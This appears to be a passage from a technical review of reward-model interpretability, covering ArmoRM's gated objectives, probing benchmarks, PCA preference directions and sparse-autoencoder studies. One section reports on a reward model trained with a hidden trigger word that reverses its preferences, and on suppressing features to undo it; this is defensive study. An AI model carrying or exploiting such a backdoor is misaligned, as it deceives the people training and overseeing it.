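
Most of the 19 scores correlate strongly with verbosity, so the model subtracts part of the verbosity score from each:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}$$

The constant $\lambda_i$ makes the rank correlation between $r_i'$ and $r_{\text{verb}}$ zero across the responses in UltraFeedback, so the correction could be too strong or too weak on other data. In Nadaf's tests, making an answer three to four times longer had an effect size of −0.02 on ArmoRM, compared with −1.13 on Skywork. This is expected if the correction works, but he used only three pairs.

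Finally, a gate combines the 19 corrected scores. This small neural network takes the state at the prompt's last token and outputs 19 nonnegative weights, $g_i(x)$, that sum to 1. The researchers trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference data sets and kept the rest of the model frozen. They wanted safety to have a large weight for prompts that invite dangerous answers and a small weight for requests for help with mathematics.

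A reward model can have several outputs without a gate. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, a linear layer turns the state at the end of the response into five scores, one for each HelpSteer attribute. The model therefore has five reward directions, and a developer who takes a weighted sum of the scores creates a sixth.

### One direction for each prompt

Because every step after the gate is linear in $z$, ArmoRM's score is a single dot product:

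$$s = w_{\text{eff}}(x) \cdot z, \qquad w_{\text{eff}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,(w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verb}})$$

In ArmoRM, the effective direction $w_{\text{eff}}(x)$ depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so ArmoRM scores them along the same direction, as a reward model with a single reward direction would.

For example, suppose there are only two objectives, helpfulness and safety, and no verbosity correction. A response with full instructions scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.4 and 0.9. Suppose also that these scores are the same for two prompts, so that only the gate's weights differ. For a prompt about sharpening a kitchen knife, the weights are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. For a prompt about taking a knife through airport security, they are 0.2 and 0.8.

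| Response | Score, sharpening | Score, airport | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The instructions score 0.39 higher than the refusal on the first prompt and 0.38 lower on the second. With equal weights, the refusal scores slightly higher on both.

*Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the model's documentation page by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, gives the actual coefficients for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". After the verbosity correction, the three largest in absolute value are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction-following.

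Code complexity has the largest coefficient even though the prompt has nothing to do with code. This can happen because the gate's training rewards any combination of rows that ranks responses well, whatever the rows are called. An objective's effect on a pair also depends on more than its coefficient, which is multiplied by the difference between the two responses' scores on that row. If both lists of synonyms score the same for code complexity, the row has no effect on which list is preferred.

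### What the average row measures

Nadaf's library uses the plain average of the 19 rows as ArmoRM's reward direction. He calls this the right approximation for aggregate analyses but warns that any single direction is misleading if it hides the gate. The average gives every row a weight of 1/19, or about 0.053, including verbosity, which has a negative coefficient for the synonyms prompt. The average would be the effective direction only if the gate weighted all the objectives equally and there were no verbosity correction, or if different coefficients happened to produce the same vector.

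Averaging may explain why ArmoRM's concept directions have such low cosines with its reward direction. If the 19 rows were perpendicular and equally long, each would have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$ with their average. A concept with a cosine of 0.34 with one row and zero with the others would then have a cosine of 0.08 with the average. These values happen to match the highest concept cosines that Nadaf reports for Skywork (0.34) and ArmoRM (0.08). If the rows instead had cosines of 0.5 with each other, each would have a cosine of 0.73 with the average, so averaging would dilute them much less. The weights are public, so anyone could check which case is closer to ArmoRM's.

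Longer rows also contribute more to the average, and rows fitted to little data may be longer because they have fitted noise. The OpenOrca row has 4,096 weights and about three training examples per weight, while the UltraFeedback rows have nearly 60 examples per weight. Penalizing large weights during the regression would reduce this problem.

Averaging can also produce the tiny final gaps that make crystallisation depths unreliable. In the knife example, the model has a clear preference on both prompts, but the gap along the average is only 0.05 and has the wrong sign on the sharpening prompt.

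#### The layers come from a model with one output

Wang and colleagues took ArmoRM's layers from FsfairX-LLaMA3, a single-output reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and one of the eight models that *HARVE* later edited. They removed its head, froze its layers and fitted 19 new rows, one per objective, to its final hidden states. ArmoRM's hidden states are therefore those of a single-output model, and no layer was trained to write along the new rows.

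Both models' layers come from single-output training, so ArmoRM's scattered depths and varied top components must come from the axis Nadaf projects onto or from other differences between the two models, such as their training data. This undermines his view that the pattern reflects ArmoRM's multi-objective design.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the reward lens on one set of hidden states with three axes: FsfairX's original head, the average row and the effective direction for each prompt. Computing the effective direction takes almost no extra computation, since ArmoRM already outputs its gate weights. If the depths were late and consistent when measured with the original head but scattered when measured with the average row, the scatter would be an effect of the axis.

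ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX, whose layers it shares. It scored higher on hard chat (76.8 vs. 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 vs. 86.4), but lower on ordinary chat (96.9 vs. 99.4). Both models produce the same response states, so FsfairX's weight vector missed information in them that helps to rank responses. Wang and colleagues don't compare the gate with fixed weights, or with a single row retrained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to the prompt.

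### Whether the rows measure what their names suggest

Named objectives should make a score easier to explain. Wang and colleagues give the example of a score that is 40 per cent due to helpfulness and 60 per cent due to length, which would reveal a bias towards long answers. This explanation is correct only if the helpfulness row measures helpfulness. The RewardBench results can't establish that, because the benchmark tests only the combined score.

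The documentation page compares one prediction with human ratings, for a list of synonyms from HelpSteer's validation set:

| Attribute (0 to 4) | Human rating | ArmoRM's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 |

The predictions are all a little low but in roughly the right order. Even good predictions over many responses wouldn't show that each row measures a separate quality. If helpful answers in the data are usually also correct, a row that detects only correctness will predict helpfulness ratings well.

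A better test would use pairs of responses that differ a lot in one rated attribute and hardly at all in the others. On pairs that differ only in helpfulness, the helpfulness row should rank the responses better than the other 18 rows do. Ordinary preference pairs are unsuitable because the chosen response is often better in several ways, or better in one way and worse in another, so a row could measure its attribute perfectly and still fail to predict which response people chose.

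The test also has to use the right name for each row of the weight matrix. The rows are only numbered, and their names come from an ordered list on the documentation page. An audit that used a different list, or the same list in another order, would test names that the model's developers never gave to those rows.

### Cosines between quality dimensions

Nadaf also compared the directions for four quality dimensions. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. His library classifies two directions as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. Neither model had any orthogonal or conflicting pairs.

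Skywork has only one output, so its four directions must come from hidden states. To get each one, the library averages the difference in final-layer state between preferred and dispreferred responses for that dimension. For ArmoRM, the library can do the same or compare rows of the head directly. Nadaf doesn't specify which he did, so the two ranges may describe different kinds of vector.

Some alignment in Skywork is expected because the model usually scores preferred responses higher, which gives each average difference a positive component along $w_r$. If two directions each have a cosine of $c$ with $w_r$ and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is $c^2$. Even the lowest value, 0.534, would then require a $c$ of about 0.73. Unless the four directions are that close to $w_r$, they must share something else, such as a general difference between careful and careless writing.

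Two objectives can rank a pair of responses differently even when their directions have a high cosine. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.87)$ have a cosine of 0.5, but if the hidden states of two responses differ by $(1, -1)$, the first direction scores one response higher by 1 and the second scores the other higher by 0.37. Perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent scores either. If the two entries of every hidden state are equal, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ always give identical scores. Whether objectives conflict in practice depends on the responses as well as the weights, so counting how often two rows rank responses differently would be more useful than comparing cosines.

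### Several qualities behind one output

A reward model with one output may still represent several qualities in the state its head receives. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Preference Representations* with MRMBench, a benchmark that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of responses rated for harm, and the rest come from HelpSteer.

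Each dimension had its own linear classifier, trained on the frozen reward model's final-token state with about 10,000 to 15,000 examples and tested on about 1,000 more. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

The best model in Huo and colleagues' main comparison, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 79.6 per cent on the easy version and 67.0 on the hard one. A baseline built on the same chat model averaged 75.2 and 62.0. No model ranked near the top on all six dimensions. The researchers conclude that reward models capture human preferences but have difficulty capturing every dimension at once.

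The accuracies give reason to doubt the first part of that conclusion. Five of the 11 reward models in the comparison score exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity in the easy version. Two unrelated models, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 2 billion, have the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, although in a different order, perhaps because of a mistake in the columns. Classifiers that always predicted the more common label would produce matches like these. They would average about 74.4 per cent without using the hidden state, barely less than the baseline's 75.2. Harmlessness is the clear exception, with accuracies ranging from 54.5 to 90.9 per cent.

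Huo and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on each dimension of the hard version correlates above 0.8 with how well a language model does after PPO training against that reward model. But their ten reward models differed mainly in how many preference pairs they had trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000, so any measure that improves with more training data would probably correlate with performance after PPO.

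#### Responses far from every known dimension

The researchers then looked for the dimensions that a particular score relies on. They grouped the hidden states of labelled examples into clusters, such as harmful and harmless responses, and computed the centre of each. They then measured the distance from the final hidden state of a new prompt and response to every centre. They interpreted a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on the corresponding dimension. For instance, a prompt about making a pipe bomb was close to the harmlessness centres.

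Some prompts and responses were far from the centres of all six dimensions. Huo and colleagues suggest that the model scores these using something other than the qualities they labelled, but say the mechanism remains uncertain.

The distance from a response's state to a centre can't show which qualities the head uses. Suppose $w_r = (1, 0)$, and the centres for harmful and harmless responses are $(0, -5)$ and $(0, 5)$. A response with the state $(0, 5)$ is at the harmless centre, but harmlessness has no effect on its score because the second entry of $w_r$ is zero. A better measure of reliance would be the dot product of $w_r$ with the difference between the two centres, which is zero here.

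The distances seem useful as a warning that a score may be unreliable. During PPO training, the researchers discarded responses whose state was more than 140 units from every centre. The trained model's win rate was 62.5 per cent, compared with 57.3 for ordinary PPO and 54.3 when they discarded the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from one random seed. The benefit also doesn't depend on the six dimensions being the right ones, because a response far from all the labelled examples may be unlike anything the reward model can score well.

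### Several directions from the same pairs

Researchers can also look for several preference directions without naming them in advance. In 2025 Luo and colleagues proposed doing this with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, applied to differences between hidden states. Let $\delta = z_c - z_r$ be the difference between the chosen and rejected states in a pair. Without subtracting the average difference first, PCA finds the eigenvectors of

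$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \delta\,\delta^{\top}$$

The first eigenvector is the direction along which $\delta$ has the largest average squared projection. Each later eigenvector maximizes the same quantity among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes $\delta$ to $-\delta$ but leaves $\delta\,\delta^{\top}$ the same. This form of PCA therefore finds the directions in which paired responses differ most, regardless of which response people preferred. Suppose $\delta$ is $(3, 1)$ for half the pairs and $(-3, 1)$ for the other half. The first component is the first axis, which favours the chosen response in only half the pairs. The second axis favours the chosen response in every pair, but it is the second component because the differences along it are smaller.

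Standard PCA does worse in this example because it first subtracts the average difference, $(0, 1)$. Every difference is then zero along the second axis, so the one direction that predicts every choice disappears.

Developers therefore still need preference labels to decide which components matter and in which direction. This could be an advantage when people disagree, because each person could have their own weighted sum of shared components, and fitting ten weights to one person's choices takes far fewer examples than fitting 4,096. However, the components would be hard to name. PCA makes them perpendicular, while the quality directions that Nadaf measured in Skywork have cosines above 0.5, so each component would probably mix several qualities.

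### Whether preferences fit one scale

More outputs or more directions don't help if the model finally adds them up into one score for each response and the preferences themselves don't fit one scale. Suppose three people rank three answers to the same prompt:

- Ana prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Cleo prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50 per cent chance for each pair, although the raters split two to one on every pair.

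Wang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that criticise the Bradley-Terry model for this reason. But ArmoRM has the same limitation, because its gate depends only on the prompt, which is the same for all three answers. A model with separate weights for Ana, Ben and Cleo could represent their individual rankings, because each person's preferences are consistent and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined.

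Another solution is a pairwise preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that one beats the other. Such a model can represent a cycle, but it doesn't score single responses, so it has no reward direction in the usual sense. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a pairwise model built on Llama 3 8B scored 85.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX. RewardBench compares one better response with one worse response, so it can't contain cycles, and the higher score isn't evidence that they are common.

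## Splitting the reward direction into sparse features

ArmoRM's developers had to choose 19 objectives and find ratings for each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of vectors without ratings and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. If those vectors match recognisable properties of a text, such as politeness or repetition, their dot products with $w_r$ should show how much each property adds to the score.

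### From a hidden state to a sum of features

The SAE's encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of activations $f_i$, one for each feature. There are usually far more features than dimensions, but only a small number of them are active (above zero) for any one state. A TopK SAE enforces this by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that feature's dictionary vector $d_i$ and adds up the results:

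$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + e$$

Here $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector and $e$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the state that the SAE does not reproduce. The SAE is trained to make $e$ as short as possible.

Suppose the SAE reads the final token's state after the final norm. The head is linear there, so the score splits exactly:

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i) + w_r \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + w_r \cdot e + b$$

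The feature's reward alignment, $w_r \cdot d_i$, is the same for every text. When we subtract one response's reward from another's, both constants cancel, and each feature contributes its alignment times the difference in its activation.

For example, let $w_r = (1, 2)$, let $b$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ be zero, and let the dictionary have three features:

| Feature | $d_i$ | $w_r \cdot d_i$ | Activation, chosen | Activation, rejected | Contribution to gap |
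|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Polite | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Repeats itself | (0.6, −0.8) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The features reconstruct the two states as $(2, 1)$ and $(1.6, -0.8)$, which would score 4 and 0, a gap of 4. Suppose the real states are $(2.1, 0.8)$ and $(1.5, -0.5)$. Their scores are 3.7 and 0.5, so the real gap is 3.2, and the reconstruction errors account for the difference of −0.8. The squared lengths of the errors are only 1 and 4 per cent of those of the states, yet the features overstate the gap by a quarter. The SAE's training loss weights all directions equally, so a reconstruction can be good overall but poor along $w_r$.

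If the SAE reads the raw state before the norm, $u$ (the head with the norm's gains folded in) replaces $w_r$, and every term except $b$ is divided by $\text{rms}(h)$. The two responses have different divisors, so $b_{\text{dec}}$ no longer cancels.

Nadaf's *reward-lens* library includes an approximation of this decomposition that omits $e$ and the norm's divisor, but he had not run it when he published the paper. He proposes to test whether a few features have much larger alignments than the rest, and whether a small number of features can explain most of the variation in reward on new texts. The first test needs a baseline, because a few features will stand out even if the dictionary has nothing to do with reward. Among 65,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine with $w_r$ would be about 0.07, over four times the typical one. A highly aligned feature also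 matters little if it almost never fires.

### Features from earlier layers

At a middle layer, $w_r \cdot d_i$ measures only the feature's direct effect, not its effect through later layers. A feature at an earlier token has no direct effect.

To measure the whole effect, a researcher can ablate the feature by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the state and rerunning the remaining layers. With tens of thousands of features this is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect first with attribution patching:

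$$\text{drop in score when feature } i \text{ is removed} \approx f_i\,(\nabla_h r \cdot d_i)$$

The gradient here is that of the final score with respect to the middle layer's state, so it takes the later layers into account.

Suppose a feature's vector is perpendicular to $w_r$, so their alignment is zero, but a later layer adds $\max(0, f - 1)$ along $w_r$ when the feature's activation is $f$. At $f = 3$, removing the feature lowers the score by 2, ignoring the norm. The gradient at that point is 1, so multiplying it by the activation gives an estimated drop of 3. Integrated gradients instead multiplies the activation by an average of the gradient at several points. Averaging at a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the activation gives a gradient of 0.75 and a better estimate of 2.25.

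### Five studies and what they measure

Three of the five studies below apply SAEs to trained reward models: *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024), *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (ICML, 2026). The other two build new reward models on sparse features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) presents SARM, and *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) presents a system built from ordinary language models. None of the five studies ranks features by $w_r \cdot d_i$ at the last layer.

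| Study | Layer | Tokens | How it ranks features | How it tests them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs and Brinkmann | 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20 | All | Estimated effect on the score | Removes them and reruns the model |
| Li and colleagues | Three quarters of the way up | Last of each sentence | Difference in activation between chosen and rejected responses, then a safety rating by GPT-4o | Changes the training data and retrains |
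| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | 12 | Average over the response | Rise in activation after a change of wording | Suppresses them |
| *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* | Half-way up | Last | Weight in the new head, or activation difference as in SAFER | Changes a weight in the new head |
| *SparseRM* | 13, 15 or 31, depending on the model | Last | How much more often they fire on one side of the pairs | Compares them with random directions |

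### Finding quirks in an existing reward model

Riggs and Brinkmann studied a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the older language model GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. They trained an SAE with about 32,000 features at each of six layers. They selected the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps from about 160,000. They estimated every feature's effect at every token with four-step integrated gradients, then ablated the top 300 features one at a time. This took roughly a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all of them.

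Several of the sparse features respond to surface patterns: admissions of ignorance, repeated text, parts of web addresses, exchanges of thanks, and statements that the user is right. Removing the "I don't know" feature raised one chosen response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's reward unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there.

They then wrote short texts to check what the features meant. Adding stock courtesies or concessions to an answer could raise its reward without improving its content, and ablating the matching features lowered it again. This is good causal evidence, since the effect of each ablation passes through the model's remaining layers and its original head. But the ablations rarely accounted for the whole difference in reward. For example, some difference remained between responses with and without web addresses after the five strongest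 web-address features were ablated.

A commenter on the post asked whether people could find the same quirks by reading and editing high-scoring responses. Riggs replied that features also reveal accidental changes, such as the final full stop someone might delete while shortening a response to test for length bias. He had not compared the two approaches.

Another reader thought the features looked very superficial, and Riggs blamed the weak base model and noisy data. A third reader counted web addresses in HH-RLHF and found "https://" in only the rejected response in 940 training pairs, and in only the chosen response in 199. A model that penalises addresses has therefore learned a crude but real pattern in its data. The same reader suggested that the model might behave more sensibly on ordinary responses than on the researchers' artificial ones.

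### Finding the training pairs that teach safety

Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety pairs, then trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on their hidden states. They ranked each feature by

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activations on chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 that got a 5.

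They used these features to find the pairs in which the chosen response looked much safer than the rejected one, swapped the labels of those pairs, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench with 5 per cent of the labels swapped.

| How they chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
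| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By the safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features picked out pairs that matter for safety and little else. Removing the 4 per cent of pairs with the lowest safety scores also raised safety accuracy slightly, by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one.

The experiment is more about the data than the reward head. A feature can differ sharply between chosen and rejected responses even if the head ignores it. Li and colleagues leave changing the features' activations inside the model to future work. They also didn't compare their method with an ordinary safety classifier applied to the text, which might have found many of the same pairs.

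### Features that change when the wording does

The most demanding test of a preference feature is whether it still holds when the wording changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* covers four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, one of which other researchers had trained to reverse its preferences when a trigger word appears. The researchers took response pairs that each model ranked correctly and changed the text in one of three ways. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the words the score was most sensitive to until the ranking flipped, added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one, or inserted the trigger word.

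They then trained a small classifier to tell original pairs from altered ones, using the absolute difference between the two responses' average activations. On paraphrased HH-RLHF pairs, the classifier was 92 to 95 per cent accurate with SAE features but only 51 to 56 per cent with raw hidden states.

The SAE can't add information that the hidden states lack, so the raw classifier may have done poorly partly because of the order of operations. The researchers averaged the raw states over the tokens, but they applied the SAE to each token before averaging. If a direction has the values 3 and −3 at two tokens, the raw average is zero, while a feature that fires only on positive values averages 1.5. Any nonlinear layer applied before averaging could preserve such information, whether or not its features were sparse or meaningful. The researchers report that the SAE's advantage persists against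 other baselines.

The classifier might also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Paraphrases that leave the ranking unchanged would make a good control, because a classifier that detects unstable preferences shouldn't flag them.

#### Suppressing the features

The researchers also tried to repair the rankings by suppressing the features whose activations rose most after the change. By design, the models ranked none of the altered pairs correctly before suppression. On HH-RLHF, suppression restored the correct ranking for 26 to 44 per cent of the paraphrased pairs, and 77 to 92 per cent of the original pairs stayed correct. Suppression worked much better against the trigger word, restoring 95 per cent of pairs.

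A second method, residual correction, adds a learned linear function of the SAE features to the model's score without changing the hidden states. On HH-RLHF pairs with added warnings and reassurances, it restored 81 to 100 per cent of the rankings, but it restored only 21 to 65 per cent for paraphrases and 21 per cent for the trigger word. Because the method learns new weights from corrected examples, its success shows that the features contain useful information but doesn't show that the original head uses them.

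### Giving the features a new head

SARM avoids the question of how an old head reads the features by training a new one on them. Its developers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded every later layer and attached a linear head to the activations:

$$r = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

They then froze the encoder and trained the head and the layers below the SAE on the cleaned Skywork pairs. The score is an exact sum over features, with no reconstruction error, because the model doesn't use the decoder.

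SARM's weights are much less constrained than the alignments in an ordinary reward model. With a fixed $w_r$, two features with nearly the same dictionary vector must have nearly the same alignment. SARM built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 65,536 separate weights, so two such features can have opposite ones. A SARM weight is therefore weak evidence of how Skywork's own head would treat the same feature.

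The developers tested the head by multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else, which the developers take as evidence that the features are "causally controllable". The formula guarantees the rise, because adding $\delta$ to a weight changes the score by exactly $f_i\,\delta$, so the test is informative only about which texts activate the feature. But "everything else" combined bad responses to safety prompts with all responses to other prompts, so an unwanted rise for the bad ones could be hard to see.

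SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, even though it has about half as many layers. Most of that lead comes from questions with several equally good answers, and without them the difference in average accuracy shrinks to 0.7 points. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the SAE helps. The main comparisons don't include a dense linear head on the same shortened model, which would show whether sparsity lowers accuracy.

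#### Choosing directions by how often they fire

Liu, Li and colleagues started from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 chat models and used SAEs that other researchers had trained. For each feature, they compared how often it fired on preferred and rejected responses. A feature active on 60 per cent of preferred responses and 35 per cent of rejected ones would get a score of 0.25, however strongly it fired. They kept the 128 features most associated with preferred responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones, projected the hidden state onto those 256 dictionary vectors and trained a small nonlinear head on these projections.

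Their own controls suggest the choice of directions matters only a little. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs for Gemma 2 9B with different inputs to the head.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
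| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones, and the full hidden state did at least as well on every data set. We would expect this if many directions in the hidden state carry some information about preference, because 256 random projections would retain much of it.

The researchers reply that sparse directions generalise better. When they used each reward model to filter a language model's own answers for further training, the sparse version gave better results on all three data sets, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. They attribute this to a smaller shift between training data and generated text, and found higher cosine similarity between the two in the sparse space. But cosines in a 256-dimensional projection aren't directly comparable with those in the full space, and gains this small could be noise on test sets of about a thousand examples.

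### How much the reconstruction leaves out

The steering results in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* are an unintended measurement of reconstruction error. To suppress features, the researchers replaced the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, which deleted $e$, and then reduced the chosen activations. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 87.0 per cent to between 80.4 and 81.4 in the Llama model, and from 83.0 to between 57.9 and 59.8 in the Qwen model. Each range covers two data sets and two kinds of altered text, with a separate set of features suppressed for each combination.

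If suppressing particular features had caused the damage, it would probably have varied more between runs. The more likely cause is the deletion of $e$, which happened in every run. If so, removing the part of the state that the SAE discards lowers the Qwen model's accuracy by over 20 points. Running the model on the reconstruction without suppressing any features would show whether this is right. The trigger-word result needs the same control, since the reconstruction alone might have removed part of the trigger's effect. Subtracting the unwanted features from the original state is a safer edit because it leaves $e$ in place.

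SAEs may have the most trouble reconstructing the hidden state at the last layer, where the formula for the score is simplest. Riggs and Brinkmann found that their later-layer SAEs were less interpretable and reconstructed the states less well, and they suggest that late states in a reward model may not be sparse sums of features at all. They propose training SAEs to preserve differences in reward as well as the hidden state. Nadaf also acknowledges that SAEs lose information. Anyone who reports feature contributions from a last-layer SAE can easily report the error term $w_r \cdot e$ too, which would show how much of each gap the features miss.

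### Whether the labels fit the features

An SAE numbers its features but doesn't describe them, so the descriptions have to be added afterwards. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with human ratings for 100 randomly chosen features. Over 80 per cent matched exactly, and none differed by more than 2 points. This supports GPT-4o's ratings of how relevant each feature is to safety, but those ratings don't show whether a feature marks good or bad behaviour. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the feature's score of +0.59 means it was more active on the chosen responses. Perhaps it fires when a response discusses harm, including in refusals.

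The labels in SARM have similar problems. The texts listed for its "ethical considerations" feature include an ordinary offer to answer more questions, and those for its "derogatory and offensive" feature include a mild joke about three men in a bar. The developers concede that SAE training doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts.

Riggs and Brinkmann tested their labels by writing new texts, which is a stricter check than asking a language model to describe examples. Some of the labels failed. They couldn't change rewards as expected using features that seemed to represent famous names and films, and Riggs now suspects those features respond to items in a list.

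### Features that overlap

SAEs often split one property among several features. Riggs and Brinkmann found one feature for repeated text and another for punctuation after repeated text, with a cosine similarity of 0.14 between them. Removing both features closed more of the reward gap than removing either alone. Ranking features individually can therefore understate the effect of a property that the SAE has split.

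Different dictionaries can also divide the same score differently. In the three-feature example, the rejected response's reconstruction was $(1.6, -0.8)$, with contributions of 1 from answering the question and −1 from repetition. A dictionary with $(0, -1)$ instead of the repetition vector could rebuild the same state with activations of 1.6 and 0.8, giving contributions of 1.6 and −1.6. The total is zero either way, so we can't tell from the score which division is right.

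SARM's developers argue that changing one weight leaves unrelated properties alone because the model's features are nearly perpendicular. But SARM's score depends on which features fire together, not on the angles between their dictionary vectors. Suppose an apology feature and a politeness feature always fire together with equal strength. Weights of 3 and −1 then give the same scores, and so the same training loss, as weights of 1 and 1. The negative weight on politeness wouldn't mean that SARM penalises polite answers. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to change the two features together or find texts in which only one of them fires.
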